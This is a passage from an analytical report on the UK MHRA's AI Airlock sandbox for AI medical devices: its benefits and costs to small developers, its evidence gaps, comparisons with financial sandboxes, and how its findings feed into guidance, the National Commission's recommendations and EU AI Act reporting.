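Neither summary mentions interviews with rejected applicants, so the Nottingham finding that people saw the application process as fair comes from successful applicants and people who helped run the scheme. The Nottingham evaluators also gave the Airlock team regular feedback during the pilot. This is a sensible way to improve a new programme, but it made them partly advisers to the scheme they were assessing.

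Participants also had reason to be polite, because any company that sells medical devices in Britain will deal with the MHRA again. The Nottingham team anonymised its interviews, which helps, but only four companies finished the pilot, so officials might still guess who said what. The participants' complaints therefore deserve more weight than their praise.

### What participants gained

Pilot participants reported that they better understood where the rules were unclear and which problems to tackle next. Their safety testing became more systematic. They particularly valued the range of experts, and many wanted more direct contact with them. Unlike a large manufacturer, the hypothetical ten-person firm with the melanoma tool has no regulatory department or contacts at the Approved Bodies, and could not easily bring an NHS clinician, NICE and an Approved Body together to discuss its product.

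The Airlock also prompted firms to start work they had been putting off. One participant called the work "something we need to do anyway", and the evaluators concluded that the programme sped it up and made it a higher priority. In a small company, the same few people handle regulatory testing, sales and product development, so an outside deadline can help. Firms that were about to do the testing anyway benefit less.

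Participants also gained publicity and legitimacy, which may be the most valuable benefit commercially. The MHRA describes the tests as a snapshot of each developer's longer validation work, but a hospital manager who sees the MHRA's name in a sales presentation may assume that the regulator has checked the product. If so, an equally good competitor that the MHRA turned away would lose sales because of that misunderstanding.

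### What it cost them

Neither summary includes the cost of the staff time and testing that participants have to pay for. As an invented example, suppose the skin firm assigned two of its ten people to the project half-time for six months. That would take up a tenth of the firm's staff time over the period, equal to one person working full-time. At £6,000 per person per month, the staff time would cost £36,000, not including data or testing. Philips could spare two people for six months with little effect on its other work.

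Pilot participants found the work hard but broadly proportionate to what they gained. However, AutoMedica postponed a planned comparison of answers because running it with GPT-4o cost too much. It also lacked the time and resources for an economic evaluation of its guideline assistant. An NHS buyer would probably have asked for that evaluation.

Both phases were rushed. The Datasphere Initiative attributes this to yearly budgets, which forced the MHRA to deliver quickly and left little room for long-term planning. Several companies in the pilot felt they had prepared for deeper work but had not had time to do it. Phase 2 participants worked on several strands at once, and asked for less administration, better-run meetings and a clearer idea at the start of how much time they would need.

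Some participants found the phase 2 workshops too theoretical, or thought that people with more regulatory expertise dominated the discussion. These problems matter most to small firms. The skin firm's founder may know a lot about photographs of moles but little about the 2002 Regulations, and could spend a day listening to specialists debate the wording of a rule. Participants asked for clearer terms and a proper introduction, among other changes, and both would help.

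### The wait for guidance

The most consistent complaint in phase 2 was that there was still no clear guidance for the whole sector. Pilot participants had also hoped for practical, public guidance. One phase 2 stakeholder told Woodnewton that the "real value" would come when the MHRA turned the lessons into guidance and regulation.

Waiting for published guidance is a particular problem for small firms. A company in the Airlock learns how officials and experts think about its own product, but an Approved Body does not have to follow what someone said in a workshop. Guidance carries more weight with an assessor, and the firm can also show it to investors and hospital buyers. The MHRA promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026, about 21 months after the pilot's testing ended. A large manufacturer can wait that long, but a small one may run out of money first.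 One of the five companies admitted to the pilot went into administration before the pilot finished.

### What became of the products

The MHRA's programme page reports 11 innovators and seven regulatory challenges since 2024 but gives no figure for approvals. Neither programme report follows products after their tests ended or measures how long participants took to reach the market.

For some products, approval would be weak evidence that the Airlock helped. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort* shows that Panakeia's software for bowel tumours was already approved for NHS use when the company joined. DeepX Health's imaging platform already had clearance in the United States and the EU, although its AI component had no UKCA mark. TORTUS was also already on the market, and Tortus AI's case study, which the MHRA published in July 2026, describes it as Class I, the same class as before the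 project.

The project may have helped Tortus AI even though its product's class did not change. The company may have avoided adding a function that would have required an outside assessment, or it may be preparing an application for the higher class. A count of approvals would miss the first result and could take years to show the second. More useful measures for small developers would be how long it takes to get a certificate after applying to an Approved Body, and how often the assessor sends the file back with questions.

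Any of these measures would also need a comparison. If six of the 11 products reached hospitals by 2028, nobody could tell whether that was a good result unless they knew how many would have got there without the sandbox.

### Evidence from finance

Financial regulators started sandboxes earlier and have admitted far more firms. The FCA's own review of its first year reported that about 90% of the firms in the first round had moved towards a wider launch, and that at least 40% of those that completed testing had received investment during or after their tests. These figures may also overstate the sandbox's effect, because the FCA had picked promising firms to begin with.

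*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) compares the change in funding among firms in the FCA's sandbox with the change among firms that had not entered it. Suppose, with invented figures, that sandbox firms raise an average of £1 million before entry and £1.6 million afterwards, while similar firms outside go from £1 million to £1.4 million over the same period. Sandbox firms raise £600,000 more than before, but £400,000 of that would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect of the sandbox is £200,000.

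The researchers found that sandbox firms raised about 15% more capital after entry than the comparison firms. Their chance of raising any capital was also 50% higher in relative terms, so if 20 in 100 firms would otherwise have raised money, 30 in 100 would do so after the sandbox. Sandbox firms were also more likely to survive and to file patents. The effect on funding was stronger for smaller and younger firms, whose prospects investors find harder to judge.

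This is much better evidence than a satisfaction survey, and it bears directly on small developers. But selection effects remain a worry, because the firms the FCA accepted may have differed from the others in ways that would have changed their results even without the sandbox. Researchers can match firms by age, size and line of business, but they can't easily match them on how good the product is or how well the founders know the market. The FCA's staff could see some of this in the applications. A firm may also apply when it is about to grow, in which case its funding would have risen soon afterwards even if the FCA had rejected it.

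The study also does not show whether small firms gain as a group. Investors may see a place in the sandbox as a sign of quality and move their money from rejected firms to admitted ones. Admitted firms would then do better than their rivals, but total investment in new firms would stay the same. If the sandbox instead gives investors confidence in products they would otherwise have avoided, the total would grow. Comparing firms cannot by itself distinguish between these explanations.

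### Would medical developers see the same?

Companies in the FCA's sandbox dealt with the authority that would decide on their full licence, and they could sell to real customers during the test. Companies in the Airlock can do neither, so investors learn less from a company's place in it.

Medical products also need more steps before they earn income. A payments company can start signing up customers the week after it gets permission to operate. The skin firm would still have to satisfy an assessor and then persuade each hospital to buy. Faster answers to regulatory questions may save it months, but assessment and sales could still take years.

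Selection is probably also stronger in medicine. The Airlock admitted about one in eight applicants, compared with about a third in the FCA's first two rounds. The more applicants a scheme rejects, the more its participants are likely to differ from non-participants.

The explanation for the financial results may still hold. Investors struggle to judge new regulated products, and a melanoma tool that could belong in either Class I or Class IIa is hard to value. A sandbox that settled the tool's class would make the company less risky to back. The EU's sandboxes come closer to doing this than the Airlock does, because notified bodies must take the exit report into account.

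The MHRA could run a study like the one in finance, since it knows who applied and whom it shortlisted. In the pilot, it shortlisted nine applicants and admitted five. The four that narrowly missed out would be a fairer comparison group than the 30 or so it rejected earlier. If several applicants were equally suitable, the MHRA could also choose among them at random, which would remove the selection effect for those places.

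A study comparing participants with rejected applicants could not yet give a clear answer. Suppose half of the roughly 79 rejected applicants got a product approved within three years, compared with three-quarters of the 11 participants. The margin of error on that 25-point difference would be about 28 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 40 participants and 150 rejected applicants, the margin would shrink to about 16 points. The MHRA would need to start recording outcomes for both groups now to have an answer by the end of phase 3.

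### Cheaper kinds of help

Firms can also get regulatory advice outside a sandbox. Since late 2025 the MHRA has sold advice meetings on medical devices. Each meeting costs £987, according to the MHRA, and lasts up to an hour, starting with a 10 to 15 minute presentation by the developer. The meetings do not include consultancy on a specific product, insight into future regulations, long-term collaboration or endorsement, according to HTN's *MHRA opens regulatory advice meetings on medical devices* (2025).

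When the MHRA (2025) consulted on the service, 55% of respondents supported it and 16% opposed it. Several thought the price was high for smaller companies, because some other regulators give comparable advice for free. Respondents also asked what would happen if they followed the MHRA's advice and an Approved Body disagreed. The MHRA replied only that the service would not serve as guidance for conformity assessment. A firm that pays for the advice therefore still risks an Approved Body disagreeing with it, as does an Airlock participant after six months of work.

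The MHRA's Innovation Office also gives free, confidential regulatory advice to organisations of any size, in Britain or abroad. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, a website run jointly by the MHRA, NICE, the CQC and the Health Research Authority, brings together their guidance for developers and for organisations that buy AI. It suits a firm that does not yet know which regulator to ask.

A firm that mainly lacks evidence needs a testing facility. In the EU, TEF-Health, an EU-funded network of hospitals, laboratories and research institutes, sells testing services for health AI and charges small firms less. England has no close equivalent, and Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* calls for national platforms to test algorithms independently, with shared benchmark datasets. Such platforms could help a small developer without data more than a place in the Airlock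 would.

Finally, a firm can talk early to its assessor, whose advice most directly affects whether the product passes. EU guidance encourages notified bodies to hold structured dialogues with makers before and during an assessment. The notified body may explain what evidence it expects, but it must not help design the product. After phase 2, the MHRA recommended that Approved Bodies discuss the design of validation studies early and agree in advance which changes makers must report.

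| Help | Cost to a small firm | What the firm gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Airlock | No fee, but staff time and its own testing | Months of work on one problem with the MHRA and outside experts | Few places and no formal ruling |
| MHRA advice meeting | £987 | One hour with specialists | No consultancy on a specific product |
| MHRA Innovation Office | Free | Confidential advice | No testing |
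| AI and Digital Regulations Service | Free | Guidance from several regulators in one place | Not specific to the product |
| TEF-Health | Reduced prices | Tests in hospitals and laboratories | No authority over approval |
| Early dialogue with an assessor | Depends on the assessor | A view of the evidence it will expect | No advice on how to design the product |

The skin firm could ask the Innovation Office its question about Class I, and ask an assessor how many images of dark skin it needs. It would need a sandbox for questions that nobody can yet answer from existing rules, such as which kinds of monthly retraining should require a new assessment. Most small firms have more questions for the Innovation Office or an assessor than for a sandbox.

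Simple advice would also reach more firms for the same money. The MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026) gives the Airlock's budget as £1.2 million a year. At £987 each, that would pay for about 1,200 advice meetings, enough to give a free hour to every phase 2 applicant and more than 1,100 other firms. But those meetings would not fill the gaps in the rules. The Airlock is the better investment if it leads to guidance that thousands of developers can use, but not if it only helps seven firms a year.

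The National Commission has recommended "predictable mechanisms" for early engagement with regulators, along with educational resources about the process, according to HTN. For a small company, predictability may matter as much as price. A sandbox that accepts applications for only a few weeks at a time is hard to fit into a product plan, especially when the firm will probably not get in.

### Do the lessons reach firms that were turned away?

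A rejected applicant can read what the participants learned. The MHRA has published programme reports on both phases, the phase 2 companies' own case studies and summaries of the workshops. It has also held a webinar, sent out newsletters and written for the AI and Digital Regulations Service about the lessons. One of those pieces, *Building on the Spirit of Exploration* (Robin, 2025), presents phase 2 as a continuation of the pilot's work.

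Some firms could benefit more from reading sandbox case studies than from taking part. DeepX Health's case study deals with retraining a skin cancer tool when images of darker skin are scarce, which is also the melanoma firm's problem. The firm can use its own change plan to answer the questions that experts put to DeepX, without giving staff time to a sandbox or showing anyone an unfinished product.

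However, the two programme reports and the case studies total 285 pages, and a founder without regulatory experience would struggle to work out which parts apply to their product. None of it is formal guidance, so the founder would then have to persuade an assessor to accept the reasoning.

The pilot's full report also came too late for phase 2 applicants. Testing ended in March 2025 and the report appeared in October, three months after applications had closed. Firms applying to phase 3, however, can read the results of both earlier phases first. Neither evaluation summary indicates that the evaluators asked outside developers whether they had read the reports or changed anything as a result. A short survey of the 79 or so rejected applicants would answer that.

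### Does the regulator get too close to the firms?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Critics of sandboxes see a risk of this because officials work for months with a few companies, want the projects to succeed and rely on the companies for technical knowledge. Pilot participants said openly that they hoped to influence future rules. This is legitimate, but small firms outside the scheme have less chance to do the same.

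The MHRA has several safeguards against industry influence. Board and committee members declare their interests, and the Airlock grants no approvals or waivers, so an official who favoured a company could do little for it. Most of the MHRA's income comes from fees, but a government grant pays for most of its work on devices, and the Airlock is free for participants. The MHRA's device work therefore depends less on company money than the work of Approved Bodies, which manufacturers pay to assess their devices.

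The "firewall" that one stakeholder described protects the Approved Bodies from the companies, but not the MHRA, whose case managers met pilot participants at least once a week. The evaluators recognised a tension between giving companies constructive guidance and staying independent of them, and considered managing this tension essential to a good sandbox.

A better test is whether the Airlock's conclusions ever go against its participants, and some do. The MHRA warned that clinicians' checks may weaken over time, although Tortus AI relies on those checks to justify its product's lower risk class. Numan was told that a disclaimer would not keep an AI health coach outside medical device law.

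Other conclusions suit the companies that supplied the evidence. After AutoMedica's test, the pilot report recommended that guidance encourage retrieval-augmented generation, the technique AutoMedica had built its product on. After the study by Newton's Tree, which sells monitoring software, the report recommended guidance to support continuous monitoring of AI devices. Both recommendations are reasonable. Many companies use retrieval, and the report also advised testing for other errors, such as omissions, after any adjustment to a model. But the MHRA did not have the pilot's test data, so it relied on analysis by companies with a commercial interest in the results.

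This influence doesn't require bad faith, because officials tend to recommend what they have seen work, and they have seen only what the participants brought. A small firm with a different way of reducing hallucinations could later find that assessors expect retrieval because an early participant used it. The MHRA can reduce this risk by getting evidence from someone with no commercial interest in a technique before writing it into guidance. Woodnewton's proposals for a larger expert committee and more involvement of patients and the public would also help.

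Whether small developers benefit will matter more in phase 3, which invites applicants to propose solutions to the problems of monitoring AI devices. A company that shows the MHRA how monitoring should work may also sell monitoring software, and every small device maker could end up having to buy something similar.

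## How sandbox findings become guidance and law

Findings from the AI Airlock are not binding unless they are written into a rule. The MHRA can publish guidance itself, but changing the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 requires ministers and Parliament. Standards such as ISO 14971 are set by international bodies in which the UK is one of many members. Whether a finding leads to new guidance, law or standards therefore depends on who has to act as well as on the quality of the evidence.

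### From a gap to a recommendation

In the pilot, the MHRA, the firms, the expert committee and the Approved Bodies' association all suggested documents for the regulatory gap analysis. The MHRA and each firm then reviewed different sets of documents, so the MHRA expected their findings to differ. A gap that only one project reported may be specific to that product, or it may be in a document that the other teams did not review.

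Some gaps were questions that the 2002 Regulations don't address, such as explainability, or don't settle, such as whether a maker may use synthetic data as evidence. Other gaps appear only when two sets of rules apply to the same output. A hallucination in a clinical note can count as a matter of device performance, which the maker covers in its claims. Once the note enters the patient's record, regulation 17 of the rules under the Health and Social Care Act 2008, which concerns the accuracy of records, also applies. A maker could truthfully state that its tool makes an error in 2% of notes, and a clinic using it might still breach its own duty. A device lawyer or a clinic manager working alone could easily miss this.

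The MHRA turned gaps into recommendations by assessing the evidence behind each one and deciding whether it called for a policy change or more research. It had high confidence in points that both a firm's test and a workshop supported. That standard is generous, because the workshops discussed the same problems as the tests, and expert agreement with a result does not replicate it.

The MHRA says the pilot produced 40 recommendations, and the programme report sets out 12 of them. Ten of the 12 are for new or clearer guidance. One is for the MHRA to take a position on AI-written text that differs measurably from human reports but scores better, and the other is for more use of the incident reporting systems. None involves changing the regulations.

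Phase 2 added 31 recommendations. The main ones from both phases fall on different organisations:

| Who would have to act | Pilot | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA | Write guidance on synthetic data, language models, explainability and monitoring | Update its guidance on software qualification and intended purpose, and write guidance on change plans and on testing AI-based IVDs |
| Manufacturers | Set alarm thresholds using clinical as well as technical advice, and retest for omissions after adjusting a model | Review the intended purpose and human oversight throughout a product's life |
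| Approved Bodies | None of the 12 | Discuss the design of validation studies early, and agree in advance which changes makers must report |
| Hospitals and the wider health system | Train users and report more faults | Explore forms of governance that several organisations share |

The MHRA can carry out everything in the first row without anyone else's approval. The last row is the least likely to produce a visible result, because no single organisation is responsible for it.

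### Four findings and what became of them

After Philips's test raised the question of synthetic data, the MHRA recommended guidance on what counts as good synthetic data and when makers may use it in validation. Another research programme was already studying synthetic data for AI medical devices, and its report appeared on the website of the PHG Foundation, a think tank, in 2025, after the pilot had closed. The MHRA considers that this report addresses its recommendation to develop best practice. But the report is not the regulator's position, and the MHRA wanted further work on language models that check the output of other language models. In February 2026, workshop experts still could not tell DeepX Health whether synthetic images of dark skin would count as evidence, and by early December the MHRA appeared to have issued no guidance on this. The MHRA had aligned its recommendations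 with the other programme's findings, so it is hard to tell how much influence the Airlock itself had.

In October 2025 the MHRA recommended that guidance explain how to evaluate and reduce hallucinations, and encourage retrieval from verified sources. Some members of a pilot workshop had suggested sorting uses of language models by risk. Models would always need human oversight where an error could be severe, clinicians would closely supervise models that write or summarise notes, and administrative uses would need the least control. Fourteen months after the recommendation, neither the guidance nor an official version of this scheme seems to exist.

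The MHRA has published guidance on ambient voice technology, software that listens to consultations and writes notes. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that these products are not medical devices under the current rules if they are intended only to transcribe, summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. The MHRA advises users of these exempt products to consider carefully what information and practices they need for safe deployment. The clinic therefore has to manage the risk of invented text, and new device guidance on hallucinations would not apply to the products' makers.

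The same guidance is the most concrete result so far on software qualification, the question of which software counts as a medical device. Tortus AI had brought that question to the Airlock, with code suggestions as one of its examples. The MHRA says that suggesting codes for review does not by itself make a product a medical device. This doesn't settle what to do about a note-taker whose output drifts from its intended purpose, because the exemption depends on what the maker intends, and Tortus AI measured what the software wrote.

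Judging by the timing, the Airlock could have shaped this guidance, but the documented link is to the National Commission. According to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* page, the Commission's job included advising on interim guidance for urgent areas of uncertainty. Numan's question about when a wellbeing coach becomes a device still has no published answer.

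Change plans are the closest to becoming law, but the Airlock probably influenced them least. The draft regulations that would give them a legal basis came out in May 2026, a month before the phase 2 report. The pilot's gap analysis had already listed guidance on change plans among existing frameworks, so the idea is older than the sandbox. By May, MHRA officials had seen some results from the February workshops, but they had decided to legislate without waiting for the published findings.

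The Airlock is more likely to influence the details that a regulation leaves to guidance, such as how a maker should rank its measures when an update improves one and worsens another. The MHRA promised draft guidance on changes by December 2026, but the draft does not seem to have appeared in the first days of that month. Once it is published, readers will be able to compare it with NHS England's trial plan. The workshop's concern about small changes adding up would suggest comparing each update with the version originally approved. If the draft tells makers to do this, it will be plausible that the sandbox influenced some of the text.

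### The National Commission

The MHRA launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare on 26 September 2025 as an independent advisory group with no statutory powers. Alastair Denniston, a consultant ophthalmologist, chaired it, and Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, was his deputy. They were asked to recommend a new framework for medical AI, a much broader task than the Airlock's search for gaps.

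The Commission's call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and received 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, 65% wanted more done on post-market surveillance, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. Respondents chose to take part, and people content with the rules had less reason to do so. The figures are good evidence that many informed people see a problem, but they don't show what share of doctors or developers do.

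The Commission also used methods that avoid some of this bias, including nationally representative polling with the research company Ipsos. The Health Foundation, a charity, held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants put accuracy first and treated human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. The UK government says more than 12,000 people contributed in all.

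The Commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its central conclusion was that a single check before sale does not suit products that change quickly and depend on the people and data around them. It therefore recommended monitoring devices throughout their working life and letting makers get future changes authorised in advance. It also wanted a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that deals with the known weaknesses of Class I self-declaration. It thought some products in that class may need more oversight before use.

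Other recommendations from the Commission concern organisations that the MHRA does not regulate as device makers. Contracts between makers and health providers should set out which risk controls each side has agreed to. Such contracts would partly answer Octopath's question about who is liable when a hospital changes its staining method. Health departments should develop a toolbox that helps hospitals judge whether they are ready to use a particular AI product. The Commission also wanted the MHRA to be able to fine manufacturers, and the public to be able to look up a specific device's safety record.

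The Commission advised extending the use of sandboxes to develop and test best practice and safe ways of deploying AI. The Airlock has so far been strongest at finding where the rules fail. Under this advice it would also test solutions, as its third phase has begun to do for monitoring.

### Did the Airlock shape the Commission's advice?

The MHRA has repeatedly said that findings from the Airlock pilot have informed the Commission's work or will do so. In October 2025 it wrote that they were "already being channelled" into the Commission. In the pilot report, it promised that the Airlock would supply the practical evidence the Commission needed.

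The Commission's two published lists of its sources give little support to this, since neither includes the Airlock. The foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) lists conversations, public dialogues, surveys, the call for evidence, expert working groups and international engagement. The notes to the press release list the call for evidence, roundtables, polling and the Health Foundation's reviews.

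The Commission may have used the sandbox's findings even though two short lists omit the sandbox. The MHRA created both the Commission and the sandbox, and its staff could have passed on results informally or through the working groups. The Commission's recommendations also agree with the Airlock's on monitoring, planned changes and the limits of self-declaration. But many respondents to the call for evidence agreed on these points too, and Haris Shuaib, chief executive of the pilot firm Newton's Tree, supported continuous monitoring on the basis of his company's daily work in the NHS. The Commission could therefore have reached the same recommendations without the sandbox. Establishing whether a particular test changed a particular recommendation would require the Commission's working papers.

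Influence in the opposite direction is much better documented. The Commission's recommendations directly informed the testing themes of phase 3, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Denniston called the choice of themes an early sign of the shift in practice the Commission wanted, as Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports.

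### Learner plates for medical AI

The Commission's most novel proposal is staged authorisation. New AI models would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation once there was evidence that they were safe and worked in practice. The Commission compared this to the L-plates that learner drivers must display in Britain. Developers would collect the evidence for full authorisation by deploying their products with health providers that could demonstrate they were ready for AI.

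A product's output doesn't affect patients' care in the Airlock, but it would under staged authorisation. GPs in a few practices would see the hypothetical melanoma tool's score while deciding whom to refer. Its maker could then learn how GPs act on low scores, which tests on old photographs cannot show. Each stage would end with a decision to widen the permission, keep it narrow or withdraw it, whereas the Airlock ends with a report.

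Patients would face a risk that they don't face in the Airlock, so the limits matter. One limit could be a rule that GPs refer any mole that worries them, whatever the tool's score. Another could be the number of patients, though a smaller number would put fewer people at risk but produce less evidence. Suppose the first stage covers 2,000 patients with a worrying mole, of whom 20 have melanoma, and the tool passes if it misses no more than one. A tool that catches 95% of melanomas on average would pass 74% of the time, and one that catches only 85% would still pass 18% of the time.

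With 10,000 patients and 100 melanomas, a rule allowing up to nine misses would pass the good tool about 97% of the time and the bad one about 6%. The regulator would make far fewer mistakes, but five times as many patients would have depended on a tool without full approval. Testing in stages could reduce this problem. The first stage would check only for gross failures, and each later stage would require stronger evidence from more patients.

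Choosing hospitals that are ready for AI makes the first stage safer but distorts the evidence, because well-prepared sites probably have better cameras and more time to check results. A tool that does well there may do worse in a small practice, so at least one later stage should include ordinary sites. A small newcomer might also struggle to find a first site, much as it would to meet the Airlock's data requirement, while a firm that already works with a large teaching hospital would find one easily.

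The Commission wants the MHRA to introduce staged authorisation, but several legal points are open. Approved Bodies currently assess devices, and it is not settled whether they or the MHRA would decide that a product could move up a stage. It is also unclear whether a product in its first stage would carry the UKCA mark, and how the scheme would fit with the rules on clinical investigations. Patients harmed during a stage would need a route to compensation. The Commission has asked the Department of Health and Social Care to bring health organisations together on redress for AI generally.

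### The government's answer

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) runs to 42 pages and gives initial next steps for each of them. The dated commitments are few:

| When | What |
|---|---|
| 6 October 2026 | The MHRA opens applications for phase 3 of the Airlock |
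| By December 2026 | Draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices |
| During 2027 | The MHRA begins consulting on how to qualify and classify AI devices |
| By spring 2027 | A roadmap with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations, followed by regular progress updates |
| No date | Staged authorisation |

The government promised only to explore new pathways for staged authorisation, as Robinson (2026) also reports in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*. Its acceptance of the recommendation therefore does not mean that any product will soon receive staged authorisation. A pathway that lets an unproven device influence care would probably need new law, and the roadmap is the earliest document likely to include a date.

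The MHRA's consultation on classifying AI devices is awkwardly timed for developers, because it could run in the same year that the draft regulations' new risk classes take effect. If the skin firm settles on Class IIa under the 2027 rules, it may have to reconsider after the consultation.

Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, thinks the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely. Hospitals would have to supply the biopsy results, staff and time needed to follow any monitoring rules the MHRA writes.

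The promised progress updates will cover the Commission's 44 recommendations, but there is no equivalent that the public can easily follow for the Airlock's 71. People interviewed for the pilot's evaluation asked the MHRA to be open about which gaps it planned to address. If the agency published the status of each recommendation and the evidence behind it, developers could see which questions it had answered, which it had dropped and which were still open.

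### What EU sandboxes must report

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires an authority with a sandbox to report what it has learned to the AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board every year, starting one year after the sandbox opens. The authority must also write a final report when the sandbox closes.

The reports must cover progress and results, including good practice, incidents and lessons. Where relevant, they must also recommend how to apply or revise the AI Act and how to apply other EU laws that the authorities supervised in the sandbox. For a medical product, those laws would include the device regulations. An authority that found the AI Act's logging rules unworkable for the skin tool could use its report to recommend revisions to the people able to make them.

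The European Commission must take the annual reports into account, where appropriate, in its work under the Act. That work includes writing guidelines and asking the European standards bodies for harmonised standards. Because the duty applies only "where appropriate", the Commission can set a report aside. The standards bodies have no duty to consider the reports, although Article 58 encourages sandboxes to involve those bodies.

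Unless a country opens its sandbox early, sandbox reports will come too late to shape the first guidelines on combining the AI Act's paperwork with that of medical device law. The guidelines are due by 1 August 2027. If a sandbox opens on the deadline of 2 August 2027, its first report is due in August 2028, the month the high-risk duties start to apply to devices. The reports could improve later editions, but developers preparing for 2028 will have to work from guidelines that no medical sandbox project under the Act has tested.

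Authorities can also publish lessons before a report is due. The Bundesnetzagentur and its partners issued their comparison of the AI Act and device law in May 2026, within about six months of the German pilot ending, though no rule required it. The MHRA has no reporting duty either, but it has published far more detail than Article 57 would require.

The EU's reports may lack detail and leave out the most useful lessons. Authorities only have to publish extracts, and in a sandbox with only one medical device, even an anonymous summary might identify the company.

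### Can a handful of products support a general rule?

The argument against turning sandbox findings into rules is that the samples are small and unusual. The MHRA chose the Airlock's eleven products because they raised regulatory problems, and the manufacturers tested the products themselves. A rule based on those results would bind hundreds of manufacturers whose products may behave differently.

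In the Newton's Tree pilot study, readers in Glasgow, one of two sites, came to agree with the AI more often. All four Glasgow readers were trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning. In Leeds, three of the four readers were radiographers with more than ten years' experience, and everyone worked normal hours. The study therefore can't separate the effects of inexperience from those of tiredness. The MHRA also accepts that a single reader could have produced much of the trend. A rule banning AI-assisted reading on night shifts would have almost no evidence to support it.

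Defenders of the sandbox reply that it aims to find out where rules are unclear, and a single product can be enough for that. Experienced regulators, clinicians and assessors looked at the same versions of Numan's coach and could not find a precise boundary, which showed that the current definition does not provide one, and testing 500 more coaches would not make it clearer. Similarly, the Glasgow result did not have to be typical to show that the surveillance rules contain no guidance for makers on changes in how readers use an AI.

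This reply is convincing, but only for some of the recommendations. Anyone reading the guidance can see that it doesn't say whether synthetic data counts as evidence, so findings from a few products are enough to recommend that the MHRA settle the question, but not to recommend a particular answer. The pilot's advice to encourage retrieval goes further, and it rests mainly on one company's comparison of two systems. The MHRA would need the same result from several products before putting a technique or a numerical threshold into guidance.

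A small cohort also can't show how common a problem is, which the MHRA needs to know to decide which guidance to write first. The applications are better evidence of this, because every phase 2 applicant chose its difficulties from the same list. Even the rejected firms have therefore told the MHRA a good deal about which rules cause the most trouble.

The EU could eventually have a larger sample than the UK. If each of 27 national sandboxes took two medical devices a year, they would produce 54 cases annually, about five times as many as the Airlock has completed since 2024. The Commission could then see whether makers in different countries have trouble with the same article of the Act. The common reporting templates are important because this comparison would work only if the annual reports describe problems in the same terms.
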